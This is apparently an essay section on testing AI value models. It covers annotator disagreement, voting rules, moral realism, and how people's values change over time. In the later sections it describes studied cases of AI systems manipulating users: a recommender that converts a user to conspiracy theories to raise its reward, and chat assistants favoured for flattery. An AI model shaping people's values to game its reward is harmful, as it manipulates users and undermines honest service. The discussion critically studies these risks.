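Once adopted, written rules depend least on this dispute, because they apply whether or not anyone held a settled view beforehand. But the dispute matters if a developer chooses the rules by asking the public. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" might get more or less support than "AI should not deceive users". They did not test this, but a developer could easily do so by giving each wording to half the respondents.

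Consistency tests rely on people to judge whether a difference between cases is irrelevant, and their answers to separate cases can't establish that. If people give different verdicts when a case says "drank heavily" than when it says "alcohol dependence", they may think the difference matters, or the wording may have influenced them without their noticing. It would help to show them both versions side by side and ask whether the verdicts should differ.

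If people don't already hold the values their answers seem to report, informed judgment on cases is the most affected reference, because it consists of those answers. More medical facts will not make a panel member's answers more stable if they have never weighed waiting time against dependents. The hospital should put its hard cases to the same people more than once, in different words, and record how often each person chose each patient. It will get fewer cases for the same money, but it will know which ones can be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

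The idea that people construct their preferences is less of a problem for reflective endorsement, because its supporters never claimed that people held the final verdict from the start. They ask only that people construct their preferences slowly, with the relevant facts in front of them. But if the verdict depends on which patient's case participants hear first, the hospital can't choose between the results by asking which view participants held beforehand.

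## When people disagree, is there a correct answer to match?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time with the judgments of crowdworkers who were helping to train an assistant. That figure could arise even if nobody made a mistake, so it doesn't show that the crowdworkers made many.

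Suppose two people judge a yes-or-no case independently, and each has the same chance q of answering yes. They agree if both answer yes or both answer no, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If two judges independently choose between two answers, and each picks the more common one with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.63 when q is about 0.755. One explanation is that every case has a correct answer and each judge gets it wrong 24.5 per cent of the time. Another is that the judges never err, but on every case 75.5 per cent of the population holds one view and 24.5 per cent holds the opposite. Two randomly chosen people would agree 63 per cent of the time under either explanation, so we can't tell from the agreement rate whether people disagree because of error or because their values differ. Asking more people doesn't help, since 1,000 people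 who each answer once will split about 755 to 245 either way.

The actual agreement rate of 63 per cent between researchers and crowdworkers has other possible explanations too. The researchers may never have been wrong, in which case the crowdworkers were wrong 37 per cent of the time. Or everyone might agree on 26 per cent of the cases and split evenly on the rest.

A tester needs to know whether the minority's answers are mistakes or sincere convictions. A value model that always gives the majority's answer is perfect if they are mistakes, but if they are convictions, it contradicts the convictions of a quarter of the population in every case.

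### Separating mistakes from differences

Reward models don't make this distinction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's religion or income, a lapse of attention, or the criterion they had in mind. Mathematically, all of these are values of one missing variable, and the reward model has to combine them into a single score for each response.

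One remedy is to train a model that gives each response a range of scores, and to measure how much of the variation the visible text explains. In one test, half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and the model was not told which were which. The text explained 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53 per cent for the two combined. The method therefore detects that something is missing, but a low figure could come as easily from careless annotators as from annotators who disagree.

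Some apparent differences in values come from asking several questions at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged the two criteria separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. Part of the disagreement over overall preferences was probably about how to weigh the two. Separating them makes the answers easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

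The most direct check is to ask the same person the same question again. If the 24.5 per cent are random slips, the two answers will match only 63 per cent of the time, but if they are settled convictions, the answers will always match. Real people fall somewhere in between, because they sometimes change their answers on close cases.

Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent results on how much researchers can learn from a few answers per person. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares either way looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, for researchers to work out which types of view exist and how common each one is.

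Asking each person twice can help show whether a split in answers comes from indifference or disagreement. Suppose each person chooses between a quiet flat and a light one, then between another such pair. If everyone is indifferent and picks at random, about half will choose quiet once and light once. If some people strongly prefer quiet and the rest strongly prefer light, almost nobody will. A tester who can pay for 2,000 answers may therefore learn more from 1,000 people answering twice than from 2,000 people answering once.

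### What the annotators are there to do

A tester who knows that a disagreement is sincere still has to decide whether it matters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles annotators can have and argues that whether a disagreement matters depends on their role, which developers seldom make explicit.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers, for example, described their 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as "aligning to our preferences", and they used 75 per cent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. If an annotator and a designer disagree, the designer can overrule the annotator.

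In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the authority role, annotators decide the matter, somewhat like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is wrong. Coyne doesn't think a single crowdworker has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

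The roles call for different people and different checks. The last column of the table applies Coyne's distinction to a finished value model.

| Role | Whom to ask | How to check their answers | When the value model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Compare them with the designers' labels | It departs from what the designers would decide |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with one another | It gets the facts wrong, even if the annotators did too |
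| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Check the sampling | It misjudges how many people hold each view |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Check the selection and the procedure | It departs from what the group decided |

The 63 per cent agreement figure means something different in each row. For annotators in the extension role it is poor, well below OpenAI's cut-off. But Coyne thinks Anthropic was using its crowdworkers as evidence, because it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. If harmlessness is a matter of fact, agreement this low suggests that many of their judgements were wrong. But if the aim was to find out what the public thinks, or to let the public decide, low agreement is not a flaw, and removing the dissenters would distort the result.

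High agreement can be equally misleading. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes 70 crowdworkers who labelled answers as harmful or harmless. After the researchers replaced their overly simple criteria, and over two months of quality checks, agreement rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent. This is a success if the crowdworkers' job was to apply the researchers' idea of harm, but it is no evidence that they came to share the same values, since they may only have learned which labels would pass inspection.

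Vague instructions create another problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. If a developer asks which response is less harmful without saying by whose standard, one annotator may apply company policy, another their own conscience, and a third their guess about public opinion. If they disagree, it is because they answered different questions, not because they made mistakes or hold different values. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement rates in published work.

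Coyne also warns against claiming that annotators have one role while using them in another. A company that advertises public input but drops annotators who disagree with its staff still makes the decisions itself, while appearing to share responsibility for them.

He advises dividing the work by topic. He would use evidence about facts for medication doses, evidence about community views for offensive language, and mostly the designers' own judgment for tone. For political controversies, he would give authority to a representative group. One of his examples is whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public has a claim to decide whether the assistant should take a stance.

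This is sensible, but the hardest cases are those where people dispute which role applies. If an adult asks an assistant for help planning a week-long fast, some people think whether to help is a medical question, while others think it is about freedom. Coyne calls the choice of role "effectively a metaethical question", meaning that it depends on what sort of standard, if any, makes a moral judgment correct. A tester can't use the three roles to avoid that question.

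### Answer keys for a divided town

Suppose the hospital with the kidney model asks 1,000 local residents about one pair of patients, and 755 choose patient A. The hospital has asked them more than once and explained the facts, so it is confident that the other 245 mean what they say. It could build several answer keys from these results.

The simplest key records the majority verdict, patient A. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a good reason to do this when people are trying to identify a fact. It shows that if independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. But if the residents are divided over values, a larger sample only shows more precisely which side is bigger. Losing a vote may also be easier to accept for people who sometimes win. If the same 245 residents lose every case, a model can match the majority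 key perfectly and never decide as they would.

Majority preference also doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would prefer to read about something else. Suppose 80 per cent are, and mentioning the grant annoys each of them by 1 unit but benefits each of the others by 20 units. Mentioning it then gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so a reward model learns to score that response higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

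The hospital could instead record the full distribution of views. A value model would then have to predict that 75.5 per cent of residents choose patient A, and a prediction of 60 per cent would count as an error even though it has the majority's choice right. People with very different ideas about ethics can accept this answer key, because a survey can check how many residents hold each view. It also includes minority views, which a key based only on the majority's choice leaves out.

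The hospital has only one kidney, however, so it needs a single decision rather than a distribution. It could allocate the kidney by a lottery weighted 755 to 245, but many residents on both sides might think that worse than either choice. A chatbot has more freedom because it can present several views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that it may be unfair for a model always to give the same answer to a controversial question, because any one answer will leave something out.

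Building a separate value model for each person avoids having to combine different people's views. The tester leaves some of a person's answers out of training and scores the model on how well it predicts them. Few people will answer thousands of questions, so developers usually assume that everyone's preferences combine the same few components in different proportions, and estimate each person's proportions from a handful of answers. A model for each group is easier to build, but people within a group also disagree, so the developer still has to combine their views.

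Personal models suit choices that mainly affect the person choosing. A woman who wants a quiet flat and a man who wants a bright one can each have a model that finds the right flat, and neither model is wrong. But a kidney can go to only one patient, so 1,000 personal models can't each allocate it. Halpern and colleagues note that even for private choices, personalisation risks narrowing what people read and reinforcing what they already believe.

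### When majorities go round in a circle

More fundamentally, majority verdicts may not form a ranking. Suppose three friends want to share a flat and have found a quiet one, a light one and a cheap one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quiet | Light | Cheap |
| Ben | Light | Cheap | Quiet |
| Cal | Cheap | Quiet | Light |

Ana and Cal prefer the quiet flat to the light one. Ana and Ben prefer the light flat to the cheap one. Ben and Cal prefer the cheap flat to the quiet one. Each friend's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever flat they choose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

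If a tester uses these majority verdicts as the answer key, no value model that ranks the flats can get more than two of the three right. A reward model fitted to the friends' choices gives all the flats the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, but every vote was two to one. Three reward models, one for each friend, reproduce the votes exactly. Halpern and some of his co-authors developed this idea in earlier work. They fitted a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed splits, and they did not sort people into groups first.

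Another response is to choose at random. A "maximal lottery" assigns probabilities to the options so that no single option beats the lottery on average in majority comparisons. Here it gives each flat a one-third chance. If one option beats every other by a strict majority, the lottery always chooses that option.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better vote-counting can't remove the difficulty. He considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required the collective ranking to put A above B if everyone does, and to order A and B based only on how individuals order those two. The only rules that meet both conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always win.

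In practice, people give up the condition that other options shouldn't matter, and there are many ways to do that. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three respectable rules produce three different winners from the same 23 votes. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

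Developers who train a reward model in the usual way also choose a rule for combining conflicting preferences, whether or not they know it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the model's scores rank responses by Borda count. This tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate.

Scoring responses by their average win rate makes the result depend on which responses the annotators saw. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. The developer then adds a clumsy paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B itself. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats the paraphrase, for an average of 70 per cent, so B now gets the higher score even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the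 developer had replaced each split vote with the majority's choice before training, A would have come first, because the scores would then depend on how many other responses each one beats by majority vote, and A beats two while B beats one. A tester who compares a value model with "what people prefer" has to know which of these rules produced the reference answers.

A rule can also reward dishonesty. Under a Borda count, an annotator who wants B to win can help B by voting against A in every comparison, even when they prefer A to the alternative.

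The remaining kind of answer key is the result of a fair procedure. The hospital might draw a representative panel of residents, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, announce the voting rule in advance, and promise to follow the outcome. The result is then ground truth in a limited sense, because it is by definition the correct record of what the panel decided. An auditor checks whether the selection, the information given to the panel and the vote were fair, and a tester checks whether the value model follows the result.

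A jury's verdict is binding even if the defendant is innocent, but we can still call it a wrongful conviction. Similarly, matching the panel's decision shows that a value model complies with the panel, which people have reason to want because the procedure is fair, but the panel could still have made a bad decision. The panel also decides only the cases put to it.

Unanimous cases are the least difficult, since almost any reasonable rule should respect them, but they are still worth testing. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind of reward model, which adds up weighted features, can score the response every annotator prefers below the alternative. This can happen because the model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, so more influential comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one.

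### The case that nothing is hidden

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) argues that it is better not to assume that people's disagreements conceal a shared answer that a clever enough system could find. If they did, all this voting might seem unnecessary. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, call the assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They find it in reflective equilibrium, ideal observer theories and coherent extrapolated volition, and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

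Their main evidence is that some disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. People disagree about whether a fair division is equal or based on need, effort or rank, and each idea supports its own way of organising work and property. If these disagreements come from different ways of life and conflicting interests, filtering them out as errors will misdescribe them.

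They also point out that societies don't need agreement to function. Drivers with different religions stop at the same red lights. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the court followed its rules. Members of opposing parties can debate and pass laws without sharing an aim. In this view, customs and institutions for managing conflict hold people together. Trying to find and install the one true set of values could do harm, because it would dismiss everyone whose outlook didn't fit.

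An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), explains how norms would take the place of a hidden target. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A norm exists when a society by convention approves of some behaviour or disapproves of its opposite. Behaviour is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers may be wrong for one that answers technical support calls, so no general ranking of jokes would be right for both.

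Verification then has to be done separately in each setting and repeated as norms change. A tester would show the comedy assistant's work to comedy writers and the support assistant's work to customers, and see what each group objects to. She would also check whether people can correct the system, for instance whether its behaviour improves after they complain. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the systems they use, within limits set by wider society, and want many overlapping bodies to share control.

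The philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020). They start from an old problem for utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being but have no common unit for comparing one person's well-being with another's. The Pell Grant calculation relied on such a unit to compare 20 units for one student with 1 for another.

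Narens and Skyrms propose that people create the exchange rate by negotiation. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the lighter bedroom. Ana thinks it matters twice as much to her as to Ben, a ratio of 2. Ben thinks it matters half as much to her as to him, a ratio of 0.5. They take turns adjusting their ratios until they agree, perhaps at 1.2. Since this is above 1, Ana gets the room. If she had given way sooner, they might have agreed on 0.9, and Ben would have got it. Neither outcome is the correct one. A value model can be right or wrong about the convention they reached, but before they reach one, there is no correct rate for it to match.

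This explains how people can settle a question that has no prior answer. An uncomfortable consequence is that the person who concedes less tends to do better. We might object that Ben lost only because Ana was stubborn, but to call that a fault in the outcome, we need a standard of fairness from outside the bargaining.

The appropriateness view has a similar difficulty. In 1950, a tester who consulted only the people with power over local norms would have approved of segregated buses. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can sustain bad behaviour, but answer that people can change norms by acting together, and that wider institutions can overrule local ones, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation. Someone still has to decide which institution should prevail. Their preference for peaceful coexistence over conquest is also a value, and some groups have rejected it.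 They defend such commitments as practical achievements of particular societies and don't claim that they are timeless truths.

They decline to assume that people will come to agree even on factual questions, because standards of evidence also vary between cultures. Those standards do vary, but the number of years a kidney lasts does not depend on them. The case for lasting disagreement about values doesn't need this claim and is stronger without it.

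### The case for a correct answer

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, people can disagree about a moral question that has a correct answer, just as they once disagreed about the age of the Earth. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two residents who disagree about patients A and B may have different beliefs about who will look after A's elderly dependents, and might agree if they knew.

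The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a hopeful version of this view in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of the main rival ethical theories agree much more than their defenders suppose. Many educated people once defended slavery, and its long decline gives this hope some support.

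J. L. Mackie had argued the opposite in *Ethics* (1977). He thought it more plausible that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than that they live that way because they have perceived its value. A realist can answer that some people's way of life has distorted their judgment, but must then identify the distortion without assuming which side is right.

Realism and convergence are separate claims, and they lead to different tests. Someone who hopes for convergence can predict that the split of 755 to 245 will narrow once the divided residents have the facts and each side has learned to state the other's case accurately. It should also narrow towards the same answer in towns that started with different majorities. If it does, the later verdicts make a better answer key than the earlier ones. If the split doesn't narrow after years of such efforts, the case for managing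 disagreement becomes stronger. Leibo and colleagues also want to treat convergence as something to study, but no experiment could reach the ideal conditions that Parfit described, so his claim could still be true however many times people failed to converge.

A moral realist can't rely on agreement alone to check a value model, because people can agree on something false. Their verdicts are evidence about the right answer, and better evidence when the judges are informed and independent of one another, but they don't determine it. A model that disagrees with everyone might be the only one that is right. A tester couldn't tell this from people's verdicts, so she would have to judge the model's reasons. Those reasons would need to be very good before she let the model override everyone else, for example by allocating a kidney against the wishes of a whole town.

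## Which values count when values change?

A tester who checks a model against one person's verdicts can still end up with two different sets of answers, because people change. Suppose a panel member answers 100 yes-or-no questions in January, each about whether one patient should come before another, and the hospital's value model matches her on 90. In June she answers the same questions again and reverses 12 of her verdicts, while the model stays the same.

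Each reversal either breaks a match or creates one. If all 12 fall among the 90 cases where the model agreed with her, agreement drops to 78. If ten fall on the ten cases where it disagreed and two on cases where it agreed, agreement rises to 98. In general, if k reversals fall on the old disagreements, agreement becomes 78 + 2k. Reversals scattered at random would lower agreement to about 80.

The figure of 90 therefore applies to January, and the hospital should report it with its date. The hospital can also work out how many verdicts she could reverse before the model might fail. Each reversal removes at most one match, so if the pass mark is 80, the model is certain to pass if she has reversed ten or fewer. Asking her to judge 25 randomly chosen cases again every few months would give a rough warning.

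How soon to ask people again depends on what the model is for. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how different preferences change. Hunger alters people's patience and attitude to risk while it lasts. Priorities also shift with age, and older people tend to put more weight on close relationships. Abstract values, such as security or achievement, last longer. A test of a model that chooses someone's lunch could be out of date within hours, while a test of how a model ranks security against achievement might hold for years.

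### Three reasons for a changed verdict

Suppose that the panel member put patient B first in January, but in June she prefers patient A, who has three elderly dependents. She could give the same June answer for any of three reasons. An evening with a frail aunt may have swayed her temporarily, so that she will choose B again by the weekend. She may have learned that the city has closed its home-care service, which leaves A's dependents with nobody else to care for them. Or she may have come to care more about dependents.

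Asking her again over several weeks will show whether the shift was temporary. Verdicts on controversial kidney cases vary so much within two weeks that this variation alone might explain 12 reversals in 100 hard cases. To find out whether she is applying old values to new information, the tester can change the file. If she goes back to B when the file lists the home-care service as still open, her values have probably not changed. The fair test is then to add the closure to the file and run the model again. If the model also switches to A, it already had her values right.

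An even better check would be to ask her in January which patient she would choose if the service closed. If her June verdict matches her January answer, that is good evidence that only the facts have changed. If the reversal persists for several weeks, across different wordings and after a return to the old facts, she has probably changed her values.

Even then, the tester should ask the panel member what she now thinks of her January verdict. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes changing one's mind about what is worth wanting from losing a desire. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost that desire, but he never decided that poetry mattered less. A panel member who now thinks her January verdict was wrong would want it removed from the answer key, but one who has only lost interest in waiting times might still think it was right.

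These checks work only for information that someone can write in a file. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* describes two kinds of change studied by the philosopher L. A. Paul. Eating a durian for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like, which is an epistemic transformation. Becoming a parent also alters what a person cares about most, which is a personal transformation. If the panel member's father goes on dialysis in March, she learns something about dialysis that she could not have learned from a file. The tester cannot give her that knowledge without the experience, which may also change her values.

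### A promise to a younger man

If the change is lasting, the tester has to decide which of the person's values to use. Parfit imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to, which he does in middle age.

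Most of us think that a person in his right mind can release someone from a promise made to him. Similarly, if a general tells his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold is a different case, because addiction impairs his judgment, while the Russian's judgment is sound. Parfit thought the Russian's wife could still believe she was bound by her promise if she saw the young man she married as a self who no longer exists and her husband as a later self who cannot release her on his behalf.

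When Parfit (1973) first told this story, the young man asked his wife to regard the older one only as a later self. In the 1984 version he says "corrupted later self". By adding "corrupted", he claims that the older man is worse as well as different, but the older man would presumably say that he had grown up.

Suppose a system trained on the young man's verdicts manages the estate in his wife's place. A tester who scores it by the young man's values at the time of the test protects him from backsliding, and Parfit argues for scoring it this way. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If Nagel's young man had to give both sets of values equal weight, he would have to think twice about signing any petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit finds this indefensible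 because it gives what the young man thinks worthless the same weight as what he thinks right. Expecting to become wiser makes no difference, because if he can already see which view he will come to hold and believes it will be better justified, he has in effect adopted it.

But the same rule would hold a man to the support for segregated buses that he expressed at 25. The rule can also make people miserable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts Parfit's remarks about poetry into a story about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will talk him into becoming a poet and keep him writing poetry indefinitely.

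A tester could instead use the values the person will have when the outcome arrives. In an example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, but he will be ninety when he goes and probably won't enjoy the rides.

Pettigrew gives the harder case of Aneri, who has job offers from the police and a conservation department. Given her present values, police work would frustrate her because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on the values of those they work with, and after joining the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. If we judge each job by the values she would have while doing it, she should join the police,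 but this standard favours whichever life would do most to change her values to suit it.

The last possibility is to let the person judge the whole course of events at the end, with the hindsight that the man above the nightclub lacked when he signed his lease. Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows how badly this can go wrong. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love the child she has and would not exchange them for another. She would then be glad of her choice, but that is a very poor reason for not waiting.

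### Weighing all the selves

Pettigrew combines these standpoints. While deciding whether to adopt a child, he came to think that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. He argues that a person making a decision should rely on her present beliefs about what will happen, but judge the outcomes by a weighted average of her past, present and future values.

In a simplified version of Aneri's choice, she now rates conservation at 8 and the police at 4. After some years in the police she would rate that job at 8.2, while after some years in conservation she would still rate it at 8. Judged by the values she would then hold in each job, the police score higher, by 8.2 to 8. If her present and later selves count equally, the police get (4 + 8.2) / 2 = 6.1 and conservation gets 8. Her later self would need more than 95 per cent of the weight for the police to score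 higher. Averaging takes both selves into account, and a small gain in satisfaction no longer justifies a large change in the person.

The calculation treats the later Aneri's 8.2 as if it were on the same scale as the present Aneri's 8. Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether such comparisons are possible. Narens and Skyrms found the same problem in comparing two people who want the same bedroom. Someone also has to decide how much weight each self gets. Parfit thought that a person may reasonably care less about a distant self with whom she shares few memories, intentions and character traits, which suggests giving that self less weight. But he was troubled by the boy who starts smoking and hardly cares what happens to him in fifty years. He compared future selves to future generations, who have no vote and need someone to protect their interests.

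People also have difficulty knowing what they will value later. Paul (2019) gives the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it recommend it, but you can't know what it is like until you are one, and she asks how far you should trust their testimony. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, conclude that in such cases people can't make well-evidenced predictions of how valuable the outcome will be for them. A value model trained on thousands of parents might predict quite well what a woman will say after having her first child. That wouldn't mean she should give those words much weight when deciding whether to have one, since becoming a parent is what would lead her to say them.

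Parfit also raised a problem for anyone who, out of modesty, averages the values they hold at different times. If a young man gives weight to his later ideals because he doubts that his present ones are better, he has equally good reason to give weight to the ideals of other people who are just as likely to be right.

I think this helps a tester decide when averaging is appropriate. The woman choosing between a quiet flat and a light one has good reason to consider her later self, who will live there. The kidney panel member has no such reason to consider hers, because neither of them is waiting for a kidney. Her June verdict deserves weight only if she has learned or understood something, and a colleague who understands as much deserves to be heard too.

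### When the system changes the person

In these examples, a job, a child or the passage of time changed what someone valued. The tester's problem is worse when the system being tested causes the change.

Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would never want to see them, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who would always want more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If each step counts at the value Bob gives it at that moment, then from three steps onwards the system does best by showing him conspiracy theories every time. It gets a high score by changing Bob's values to ones it can satisfy.

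Recommender systems that learn from clicks work roughly this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If everything is judged by Bob's final values, converting him raises the system's score immediately. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF for chat assistants is close to this, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. They may then prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves things out. Using Bob's starting values would protect him only if he didn't already believe the conspiracy theories when he began using the system. If he did, the system would keep him believing them, and draw him back in if he lost interest.

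Carroll and colleagues examined five further rules, and found a problem with each.

| Rule | What it is meant to achieve | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the values the person would have had without the system | People can change at their own pace | It gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Please the person at each moment, but leave their values to develop as they would have anyway | No influence at all | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
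| Look only one step ahead | No long plans to change anyone | Clickbait pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Choose one set of values as the correct one | A fixed standard | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may lead the person away from it |
| Act only if every self the person could become prefers the result to inaction | No self is worse off than without the system | Often, as with Bob, only inaction qualifies |

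The clickbait example shows why looking further ahead sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. A system that considers only the next click will use clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will predict that disappointed users click less. But looking further ahead also makes converting Bob worth the initial loss.

Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the system on a person's latest preferences may not undo the damage, because Bob will now ask for conspiracy theories. Retesting has the same weakness. Suppose the panel member used the kidney model every day between January and June, and its agreement with her rose from 90 to 98. The model did not change, so it can't have learned anything about her. Ten of her 12 reversals were towards the model's answers, when we would expect about one by chance. Seeing those answers every day may have corrected ten of her mistakes about medicine,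 or just worn her down. A hospital that tested only in June would see the high agreement but not the change in her answers, so it would have no reason to investigate the cause.

### Approval from the person the system helped to make

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people's preferences and tries to limit how. One of its limits is a reflective-endorsement constraint, under which a system is acceptable only if

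D(τ; θ_T) < ε.

Here τ is the whole history of the person's interactions with the system, and θ_T is what they prefer at the end of it. D measures how dissatisfied they are with that history at that point, and is high if they think some readily available alternative would have been better. The tester sets ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to tolerate.

Bob satisfies this constraint once he is a conspiracy theorist, because by then he thinks the system was right to show him the theories. He would also satisfy it if the system had left him alone, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between the two histories. Philosophers found the same problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that people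 may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

The constraint usually seems to work as a veto, because a system has probably failed if even the person it shaped objects. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is an exception. She is wondering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the novel would disappoint her by those standards, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so her regret alone does not show that an assistant advised her badly.

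In addition to final approval, Kanwal and Tran require that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would catch Bob's system if the tester can measure what he believes. It might not catch the assistant that Carroll and colleagues imagine for Alice, who asks for help with eating healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her does, and she ends up content with fast food. If she still knows the risks and has only stopped minding them, none of her beliefs has become less accurate.

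Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. They would like systems to bring the wants into line with the commitments, but their formula measures only how far the two disagree, so Alice's assistant could satisfy the constraint by talking her out of the commitment.

Their remaining constraint, a limit on influence, compares the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no system at all or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the two at step t. The system must keep the sum of Δ(t) over all steps within a budget and each Δ(t) below a cap. This is the most useful of the constraints for Alice's case because it does not depend on her approval or on any mistake of fact.

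However, the budget adds up the distance at every step, so a shift of 2 units that lasts ten months uses as much of it as a shift of 20 that lasts one. A good teacher would use up the budget simply because her pupils remembered what she taught them. As written, the cap limits the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change, so a system could use its whole budget in a single step. They leave open the size of the budget and the choice of baseline. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide for someone whose preferences were already heading towards addiction or violence.

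### Measuring a system's influence

Much of Kanwal and Tran's evidence that technology changes people comes from older platforms. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies concern moods, opinions and habits, and do not show that a system changed what anyone values.

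The recent experiments by Li and colleagues and by Blair and colleagues come closer, because some participants changed their views after talking to a language model. But neither team questioned them again weeks later, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

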